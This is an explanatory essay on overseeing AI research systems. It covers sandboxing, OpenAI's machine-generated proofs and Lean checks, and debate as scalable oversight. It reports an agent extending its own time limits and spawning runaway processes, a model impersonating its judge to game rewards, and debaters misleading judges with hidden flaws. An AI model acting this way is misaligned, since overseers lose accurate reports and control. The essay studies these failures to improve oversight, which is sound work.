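In one run, the system wrote an experiment that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person intervened. In another, it saved a copy of its work at every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries.

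All of these were small harms from exploring. Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a container (a closed-off environment within a computer) with limited storage and no internet access except to a database of scientific papers.

The researchers also saw advantages in the lack of guardrails. They had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one set of experiments, and the system detected and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. It also sometimes added charts that surprised them and differed greatly from the examples it had started with. Running the system in a container would still have allowed the fix and the charts, since neither required access to anything outside the experiment, but a rule against unrequested changes would have prevented them.

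Lu and colleagues worried more about a later system with access to a "cloud lab", where robots carry out biology experiments on instructions sent over the internet. If people encouraged such a system to find new and interesting biological materials, it could create a dangerous virus or poison before anyone could intervene, even though its overseers intended no harm.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to The AI Scientist that has more freedom to search. It no longer needs a person to supply the starting code, and it can choose datasets from a public library. Each experiment can run for at most an hour, and all of them still take place on computers.

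Yamada and colleagues were stricter about what happened to the results. They submitted three of the system's papers to a scientific workshop, with the organisers' consent and a university ethics board's approval, and decided beforehand to withdraw all three after peer review. One scored well enough that the organisers would probably have accepted it. The team also calls for more research on how to keep such exploration safe.

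Users may still have to provide much of the isolation themselves. *AI Scientist v2*, an unsigned course page, reports that the software comes with a warning about dangerous packages, uncontrolled web access and unintended processes.

A later research agent has many of the protections that Lu and colleagues recommended. According to *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), each experiment runs in its own container, which the system deletes afterwards. The experiment has 8 gigabytes of memory and, by default, five to ten minutes to finish. The network is on while the system installs software and collects data, and off while the experiment runs, although users can choose a looser setting. The system also rejects code that contains certain commands, including several that start other programs.

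These limits apply to the whole container, so an agent should not be able to lift them by editing its own experiment. They deal with most of what went wrong in 2024.

### Can a system be fast, inventive and safe at once?

Sheth and colleagues claim that in open-ended systems, improving any two of speed, novelty and safety "necessarily degrades the third". They argue for this from the nature of open-ended exploration but don't prove it. Speed here means how quickly a system produces artifacts, and novelty means how original those artifacts are.

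Part of the claim is simple mathematics. Let $A$ be everything a system could produce, $B$ the part of it that a limit allows, and $n(a)$ the novelty of artifact $a$. Then

$$\max_{a\in B} n(a)\le \max_{a\in A} n(a),$$

because the most novel artifact in a collection can't be less novel than the best one in a part of it. A perfect search therefore never becomes more inventive by accepting a limit.

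Real searches are imperfect, and a limit can help them by preventing waste. The AI Scientist wasn't discovering anything when it kept relaunching itself, so a cap on the number of processes would have made it faster and safer with no obvious loss of novelty. The claim is therefore wrong about badly designed systems, which can improve in all three respects, though it may still be true of systems that are already as good as anyone can make them.

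Sheth and colleagues give one real example, OpenClaw, a platform for software agents. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and its public library of add-on skills grew to over 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. But they don't compare OpenClaw with a slower platform, so the figures can't show that speed caused the vulnerabilities.

A better test would run the same search under different limits and measure all three quantities. Selective discovery could supply two of the measures. Novelty would be the number of wanted niches that the search fills with its first 10,000 candidates, and safety would be the share of runs in which those candidates include nothing forbidden. Using a fixed number of candidates matters, because otherwise a faster search would automatically look more inventive. The results might look like this, with made-up numbers:

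| Search | Candidates per hour | Wanted niches filled | Runs with nothing forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 40 | 60% |
| Small changes only | 1,000 | 25 | 90% |
| A person approves each parent | 50 | 38 | 90% |
| A better way of steering | 1,000 | 42 | 95% |

The top three rows fit the claim, because each limit makes the search safer but reduces either novelty or speed. The bottom row would refute the claim as Sheth and colleagues state it, because novelty and safety are both higher than in the unlimited search and speed is the same. If researchers tried many ways of steering and never got such a result, the claim would become more believable but not proven. The test would also count only the dangers on the forbidden list, so a search could score 95% and still produce something terrible that nobody had listed.

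### Do tight limits remove the benefit?

A narrow search can be useful even if it never leaves its field. Lu and colleagues credit restricted searches with significant advances in materials science and synthetic biology, though they also say that earlier automated research relied on carefully restricted searches that left little room for broad discovery. Some people similarly worry that limits on open-ended systems will either fail or work so well that they remove the reason for having such systems.

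Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make biological and nuclear weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and whom they may tell, and progress suffers badly. They leave open the problem of how to get most of the benefit of the free society with little of its risk.

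Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict open-ended AI broadly. They accept more freedom and weaker guarantees in art and games, and want slower, more cautious exploration in fields such as drug discovery. They argue that finding risks early can preserve the benefits by making harmful failures, and the excessive regulation that tends to follow them, less likely.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry about lost benefits, but not to the worry that limits will fail. Containers and restricted permissions are good practical protection against damage to computers and equipment, and they rule out few ideas. The available limits on dangerous ideas either depend on a list of known dangers or keep the search close to what people already understand.

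## What can people establish about an idea they cannot follow?

People can sometimes establish that an idea is true without following it, because a computer can check certain kinds of proof step by step. They can sometimes also test one of the idea's effects. Neither method shows what else the idea could do, and the proof check is useful only to someone who knows exactly what the computer checked.

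Mathematics is the clearest example, because its results can be checked more completely than any others and because in 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. In February, after trying a model on ten research-level problems, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Eight months later, OpenAI published hundreds of results at once.

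### The October release

The results came out on 6 October 2026, and the model that produced them was not public. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company also shared formalisations of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language).

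Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the online repository held 722 manuscripts in 372 families at release. They came from an evaluation in which the model tried roughly 4,000 problems. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so there are far fewer separate discoveries than manuscripts.

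On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's news roundup *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, this is about 156 out of 372.

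Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes that the three manuscripts had no Lean proofs, as one would expect, since a proof assistant is very good at catching a wrong sign.

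Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the share of attempted problems that the model solves, because a family isn't the same as a problem and because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

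Nobody outside the company knows how much the model directed itself. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them. If they are right, part of the collection came from a system that chose its own problems. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this, Infobae reports. OpenAI has also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

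### What a proof assistant certifies

A formal proof in Lean takes shape as follows:

1. Somebody, who may be a person or an AI system, defines every object the theorem is about in Lean's language. Most of the definitions usually come from a shared library.
2. They write the theorem as a statement about those objects.
3. They write a proof.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a single step fails, there is no certificate.
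5. A reader can ask for a list of the axioms that the proof assumes. The list also reveals whether the proof relies on "sorry", a keyword that lets an author skip a step.

A proof checker's kernel can verify a proof that nobody understands, just as an auditor can confirm that a column of a million figures adds up without knowing what the company sells. The same kernel checks a proof of ten lines or ten million, so people who trust it have good reason to believe any theorem whose proof it accepts.

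People who rely on a machine-checked proof still have to understand what theorem it proves. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The formal statement "$n-(n+1)=0$ for every natural number $n$" is therefore true, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1. Lean's designers chose this convention deliberately, and experienced users know about it. But someone who reads the formula as ordinary subtraction will believe something false, even though the proof is valid.

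A theorem can also be true because no object meets its conditions. "Every even prime number greater than 2 ends in 7" is a correct theorem because there are no even primes greater than 2. When a formal statement has 30 conditions, it may be hard to notice that no object could satisfy all of them.

A computer check guarantees the reasoning in a formal proof, but a person still has to read the statement being proved and decide whether it addresses the right question. The software company noze makes this point in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post about ten results that OpenAI published with formal proofs on 1 August.

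This is a small burden for a famous problem, because the statement is usually short and hundreds of experts know what it ought to mean. But a self-directed system may invent its own objects and prove theorems about them. Then nobody knows beforehand what the statement should look like, and readers have to understand many unfamiliar definitions before they can tell what the certificate establishes. So a proof assistant lets people accept a proof without following the argument, but they still have to understand the claim, which may be just as hard for a really new idea.

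The certificate also does not show whether the theorem is new. According to Scientific American, experts who read the August results complained that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, though both theorems may be correct.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had found one that does. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the company's AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours and spent another 17 on the Lean version. The institute that awards the prize has said only that the problem has "apparently" been solved.

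OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a team led by the Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen compared the two and found that the code does not follow the paper's argument.

They start with a much easier example. Let $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$, and suppose a student has to show that $p(x)$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$. The student claims that

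$$p(x)=(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

and that neither factor is ever negative. This is wrong, because at $x=0$ the right-hand side is −1 and $p(0)$ is 1. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When somebody gave the student's argument to a chatbot and asked for it as a Lean proof, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, and the code passed. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the student's proof is still wrong.

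A written proof and its Lean version can also use different arguments when both are correct. In another of their examples, the task is to show that a certain sum is never negative for any symmetric table of numbers. The written proof changes to coordinates in which the table has zeros off its diagonal, then adds up the squares of the diagonal numbers. The chatbot's Lean version skipped the change of coordinates and added up the squares of all the original entries. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the first method gives 9 + 1 and the second gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1. Both totals are 10, but a reader who studied the code would not learn the written argument.

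The Navier–Stokes mismatches are of this kind. One concerns a lemma that limits how rough the solution $N^{-1}F$ of an equation can be, given how rough the input $F$ is:

$$\text{paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

$$\text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Here $\|G\|_{C^r}$ is the largest size reached by the function $G$ or any of its derivatives up to the $r$th, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. To bound $m$ derivatives of the solution, the paper uses $m+4$ derivatives of the input and the code uses $m+5$. The code's bound is weaker because the extra derivative can only make the right-hand side larger. For a wave that repeats ten times per unit of length, each derivative is about 63 times as large as the one before, so the code's bound would be about 63 times as large as the paper's, ignoring the constants.

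A larger mismatch comes in a later step, where the paper bounds the effect of pressure using only the size of a velocity. The code's bound also involves how quickly the velocity changes from place to place, and the code reaches it by a substantially different argument.

This happens because the AI system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and nothing in that loop rewards the system for preserving the paper's reasoning. If that reasoning contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

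Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They object only to using the code as evidence for the paper's intermediate steps. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A second proof would support the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper in other work would still have no certificate for that lemma.

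Translating the code back into English would not solve the problem, because somebody would have to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Their argument has the same limitation as Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem about harm, since it concerns every possible text. Two competent people can usually agree on what one lemma means, although it takes them a long time. Bastounis and colleagues asked a chatbot where the paper and the code differed, but they still describe checking both by hand as "delicate and highly time consuming".

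### Correct but unreadable

Experts believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but most of them have learned very little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the 166-page manuscript "is not written for humans," though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford says people have found it very difficult to extract any understanding from it.

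This matters because mathematicians wanted more than a yes-or-no answer. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the problem, told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could provide new tools for understanding fluids, which could in turn lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. Those benefits would come from understanding why the flow breaks down, not just knowing that it does.

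Readers had similar trouble with the October papers. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones had.

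Even finding the relevant papers was hard. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

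thezvi argues that the results must be fairly reliable, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found more by now. There is something to this, especially for the most famous problems. But the argument is only as strong as the reading behind it. Suppose that 30 manuscripts contain a serious error and that people have properly checked one manuscript in ten. They would have found about three errors, which is no more than the number of manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew on the first day. When papers are hard to read, few reported errors may just mean few readers.

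An official-sounding panel can also give a false impression of certainty. OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose nine members include several of the world's best-known mathematicians. Engadget says the group confirmed the breakthroughs, but according to Mediafax, the group says that its involvement does not validate the results and that publication is a first step towards human understanding. The group's website, AGMAI, says members are not paid for the work and have no power over any company's decisions.

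On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's output for two of them. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A "shepherding committee" of five physicists is keeping the proof private and has said that it wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting three days later criticised the laboratories for such secrecy, saying that it makes needless errors more likely.

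The committee has a fair reason to wait, since a false proof of 1,147 pages could waste years of other people's time. But five people are few readers for a proof that long, and until they release it, nobody else can establish anything about it. If the proof came with a Lean version, they could publish the formal statement and the code, and outsiders could at least check the theorem.

### From a true theorem to an effect in the world

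Cryptography is an example of how little people can learn about an idea's effects from knowing that it is true. Ciphers are mathematical objects, so people can prove things about them. Cryptographers measure an attack by the number of steps it needs.

In 2011, Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack on AES-128, one of the world's most widely used ciphers. Trying every key takes $2^{128}$ steps, and their method takes about $2^{126}$. The weakness was real but made no practical difference, because a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would still need nearly three trillion years to complete the attack.

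MD5 is a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, so that people can tell if someone has altered the file. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed how to make two different files with the same fingerprint. Years later, the creators of Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in 2012, used a weakness of this kind to forge a Microsoft signature, and computers accepted the program as genuine. The weakness was dangerous there because a Microsoft service still relied on MD5, which nobody could have deduced from the mathematics.

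A report that an AI system has found "a weakness" could therefore mean almost anything. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic announced that it had used its model Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says the company spent $100,000 on the search. To judge the danger, people need to know how many steps each attack takes and who still uses the form of the cipher it targets. Lean could confirm the number of steps if somebody formalised the attack, but it couldn't confirm who uses the cipher, which depends on companies and their old software.

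In September, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that mathematical discoveries "may result in a wide range of applications", and that developing and releasing the models that make them responsibly therefore matters beyond mathematics. People who have looked at the results in computing reply that many of them are far from practical.

Matrix multiplication is a good example, because computers spend much of their time on it. The October release includes a method whose number of steps grows like $n^{2.25}$ for tables with $n$ rows and columns, compared with about $n^{2.37}$ for the previous record. For $n$ = 10,000, the new formula gives about a third as many steps, but both formulas leave out a constant factor, which can be enormous in methods of this kind. According to commentary quoted by thezvi, nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is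 faster in practice.

The same is true of subset sum, a problem closer to encryption. It is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of $n$ add up to a target. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built an early cipher on it in 1978. A method from the 1970s solves any such problem in roughly $2^{0.5n}$ steps, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a new one that takes about $2^{0.49n}$. With 256 numbers, the exponent falls from 128 to about 125.4, so the new method needs about a sixth of the steps, again ignoring constants. Cryptographers have had considerably faster methods since 2010 for randomly chosen lists, which are the kind a cipher would normally use.

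Adi Shamir had broken Merkle and Hellman's cipher long before that, in 1982, by exploiting the special way it chose its numbers. His attack did not make subset sum any easier in general. So a modest observation about one cipher may break it, even though a dramatic theorem about the underlying problem might not.

There is more reason to worry about a result from 26 October. Most experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. OpenAI says that its model has disproved this, and that the disproof "re-opens questions" about how quickly computers could do many other tasks. If the disproof is correct, people have one less reason to be confident that some problems will stay hard.

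A method that is faster than exponential can still be too slow to put anyone's messages at risk. Suppose a method needs $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps, which grows more slowly than any true exponential. For $n$ = 1,000 this is about $2^{100}$ steps, which would take the machine described above about 40,000 years. RSA, a common form of encryption, has faced this kind of attack for decades. It relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, for which people already have methods faster than exponential, and its users responded by choosing longer keys.

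People can sometimes test a consequence of an idea directly. Suppose a system outputs an incomprehensible program that supposedly factors large numbers quickly. Anyone can multiply two secret 300-digit primes, give the program the product and see whether it returns the primes. If it repeatedly does so within minutes, the tester has learned, without understanding the program, that RSA encryption is seriously compromised. The deaths of the vaccinated mice in the mousepox experiment were evidence of the same kind.

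A test in which the program fails to factor a number is less informative than a success, because the program might work only for some kinds of prime, or only on a larger computer. The tester also found the danger because somebody had said what to test for. If the same program had been presented as an improved method for compressing photographs, few people would have thought to test it on a product of two primes.

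Outside mathematics, it is hard even to write the statement that a proof assistant would check. Lean can certify that a program never changes files outside a given folder, because "file" and "folder" have exact definitions, but nobody has an exact definition of "harms people". A chemist could write a simplified model of the body and prove that a molecule does no damage in it, but the proof would apply to real patients only as far as the model was accurate.

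People who want to benefit from an idea may also need to understand it better than people who want to misuse it. Buckmaster needs to know why a flow breaks down before he can build better tools for studying fluids, but a thief with a working factoring program only has to run it. Doctors have used many drugs without knowing how they worked, though, so this isn't always true.

### Teaching people what the machine has learned

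People might be able to follow more of a machine's ideas if the machine could teach them. The best evidence comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues report extracting concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero taught itself chess as well as Go, so its approach to the game need not match a person's. Its neural network turns each board position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the lists for lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with the lists for lines it rejected, and looked for patterns that consistently separated the two. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept.

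Most patterns found in this way are useless to a student, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a pattern, and kept the pattern only if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in positions it hadn't seen. Second, they checked whether the pattern was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people, to avoid teaching grandmasters something they already knew.

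Four top grandmasters then worked without help on puzzles based on the concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally they worked on new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain why all four players improved. A player who learned nothing and had an even chance of solving each puzzle would do better on 12 puzzles after seeing AlphaZero's moves than on 12 before about 42% of the time, so all four would improve in only about 3% of such studies. But the study had no comparison group of players who solved the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Some of the improvement may come from practice with an unusual type of puzzle, or from having learned that the obvious move was often wrong.

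The grandmasters also had to work out the idea from examples, without an explanation in words. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched AlphaZero's, so a player could have learned to choose such moves without being able to say why they were good.

Still, the result is relevant because Hughes and colleagues worry that AlphaZero's games become too strange for an average player to learn from. At least a few of the best players could learn from well-chosen examples, and this might change the point at which people can no longer follow a system.

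Doing the same for a new idea in biology or mathematics is much harder. In chess, nobody doubted that AlphaZero's moves were worth learning, because it had beaten the strongest opponents available and the rules determine who wins. Someone studying an unfamiliar molecule design has no such assurance and could learn a mistake. The grandmasters also had a lifetime of training in a game whose rules never change, whereas the October release covered so many fields that Buzzard found only seven relevant papers among the 30 closest to his own.

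Schut and colleagues' first filter discarded every concept that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn, so the study also doesn't show whether people could have learned any of those. AlphaZero may still use them in its games, and an overseer who had learned every concept in the course would have no reason to notice that anything was missing.

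## Can other AI systems judge the ideas on people's behalf?

AI systems can sometimes help people judge whether an idea is true. They can also recognise many dangers that people have already described, but there is hardly any evidence that they can recognise one that nobody has. People have good reason to want this help, because an AI system can read hundreds of manuscripts in a day and may be able to follow some ideas that no person can.

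"Scalable oversight" methods let weaker judges, such as people or older AI systems, supervise work they could not produce or fully check themselves. In the simplest method, called consultancy, one strong system argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer can easily mislead the judge. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes people made in one consultancy experiment happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

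### How a debate works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding an opponent. A debate goes roughly as follows:

1. One AI system answers a question and argues for its answer.
2. A second, equally capable system attacks the argument where it seems weakest.
3. The first system defends that point, and the second attacks some part of the defence. Each exchange concerns a smaller claim than the one before.
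4. Once the disagreement is small enough for the judge to check, the judge decides who is right about it.
5. During training, the winner receives a reward and the loser a penalty.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two AI systems debating a large change to a company's software. The second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second objects to a step that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the change.

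Using debate to judge ideas depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. If they are, a system trained to win debates will learn to give true answers.

The first debate experiment was encouraging but artificial. The judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them. Many later experiments used questions about a long text. Short debates failed to make judges more accurate in 2022, but researchers then found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters also helped. The benefit was smaller and less consistent when the judge could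 see everything the debaters saw, which is the more relevant case here because the overseer of a new idea usually has the whole idea but can't understand it.

### What the latest experiments found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on ten scientific topics that most people know little about, including mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two AI systems and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Consultancy brought no improvement. A weighted vote among several judges did best, at 65.3%.

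AI judges benefited less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in a minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

People also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater might sway people less, though one that trained for months to win might sway them more.

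An AI critic helps an AI judge only under certain conditions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried five pairings of strong debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. It did not help in the other two, where the critic had no such advantage and the judge mostly summarised its objections. In a different approach, the two systems try to settle their disagreement together. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this worked better than debate for the weakest judges and worse for stronger ones.

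Training tests a judge harder than a single debate does, because a system rewarded by a judge will find the judge's weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on school mathematics, using the model's own judgments as the reward. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

A critic can prevent much of this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on harder mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and eventually did so in almost every answer. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. With a critic that trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

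The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts it. They leave open whether their result holds when nobody can check the answer, which is when people would need it.

### A flaw that neither side can find

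Beth Barnes and colleagues tested debate with human debaters and found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, according to *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of their post. They called this an obfuscated argument, a problem that better judges would not solve.

For example, suppose $x$ is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and the dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime. Both debaters know the claim is false, because a well-known test quickly shows that $x$ is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

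The dishonest debater divides all the 300-digit numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of $x$. At least one of these ten claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which one to challenge. The dishonest debater divides the challenged range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After about 300 rounds, they reach a single number, which the judge can test by division. If the honest debater guessed in every round, the chance that this number is a factor is about 2 in $10^{300}$, so the judge will almost certainly find that it doesn't divide $x$ and award the debate to the dishonest debater.

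In this case the judge could ignore the argument and run the quick test, but most questions don't have one. An honest reviewer who suspects a flaw somewhere in an AI system's 1,147-page proof, or in its argument that a new molecule is harmless, may be in the same position as the honest debater.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with different rules that don't require the honest side to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then choose one whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too low or too high. If Bob's probability is $p$, and $z$ is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, Alice earns $z-p$ for saying "too low" and $p-z$ for saying "too high", and Bob loses the same amount.

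Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice says that one of them is too low, her average reward is

$$0.9\times(1-0.9)+0.1\times(0-0.9)=0.$$

Saying "too high" also earns her nothing on average. Bob can say that her main claim is false, because he is sure that one of the ten is false, though he doesn't know which. If all ten were true and Alice knew it, she could choose any of them, say "too low" and earn 0.1 every time.

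That is a single round with an immediate verdict. In the full version, the players keep dividing the claim Alice chose into smaller claims, and a person judges only the last and smallest one. Until then, Alice's rewards depend on whether Bob's later probabilities agree with his earlier ones. The rewards grow from round to round, so Bob can't gain by lying early and telling the truth at the end.

The drawback is that an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds when its parts are slightly uncertain. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$, so a smaller $\rho$ is better. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. Up to a sixth of all the studies could be worthless without overturning the majority, and Brown-Cohen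 and colleagues calculate that $\rho$ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, $\rho$ is 100.

Under these rules, an honest Alice with a stable argument can win, and an honest Bob can on average defeat a dishonest Alice even if her argument is unstable. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, Alice loses. So the method errs on the side of rejecting good ideas, which is sensible when the alternative is a disaster. But it would be hard on surprising ideas, whose first supporting arguments tend to be long chains. (For mathematical proofs, a proof assistant avoids the problem by checking every step.)

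The method may also need a lot of computing. The bound on Bob's computing contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each round. The factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error that three later co-authors found and repaired, which shows how hard it can be to find a flaw in a long argument.

### From truth to harm

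People could hold the same kind of debate about whether an idea is dangerous. One side would be rewarded for finding harm, as few human reviewers are. Such a debate works well when the judge can settle it by looking something up, such as whether a molecule closely resembles a known nerve agent, but badly when the answer depends on what people will do with the idea in ten years. The judge also won't learn of a danger that neither debater thinks of.

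The debate can itself do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who follow the rules may still reveal undesirable information in the transcript. To show that a molecule is a practical weapon, for example, a debater might have to explain how to make it.

Some automated research systems already contain simpler safety reviewers, which approve or reject ideas. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with four of them. One screens the user's request, another monitors the discussion among the system's AI agents, a third checks how those agents use laboratory tools, and the last reviews the finished paper.

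To test it, the team built a benchmark of 240 hazardous research tasks, ten for each combination of six scientific fields and four kinds of risk. The four kinds are a user who is openly malicious, one who hides a harmful aim, one who could cause harm by accident, and one who asks for work that is dangerous to carry out. Another 120 scenarios test whether an agent can use 30 simulated laboratory tools safely. AI models drafted the tasks, and human experts checked that the risks were real.

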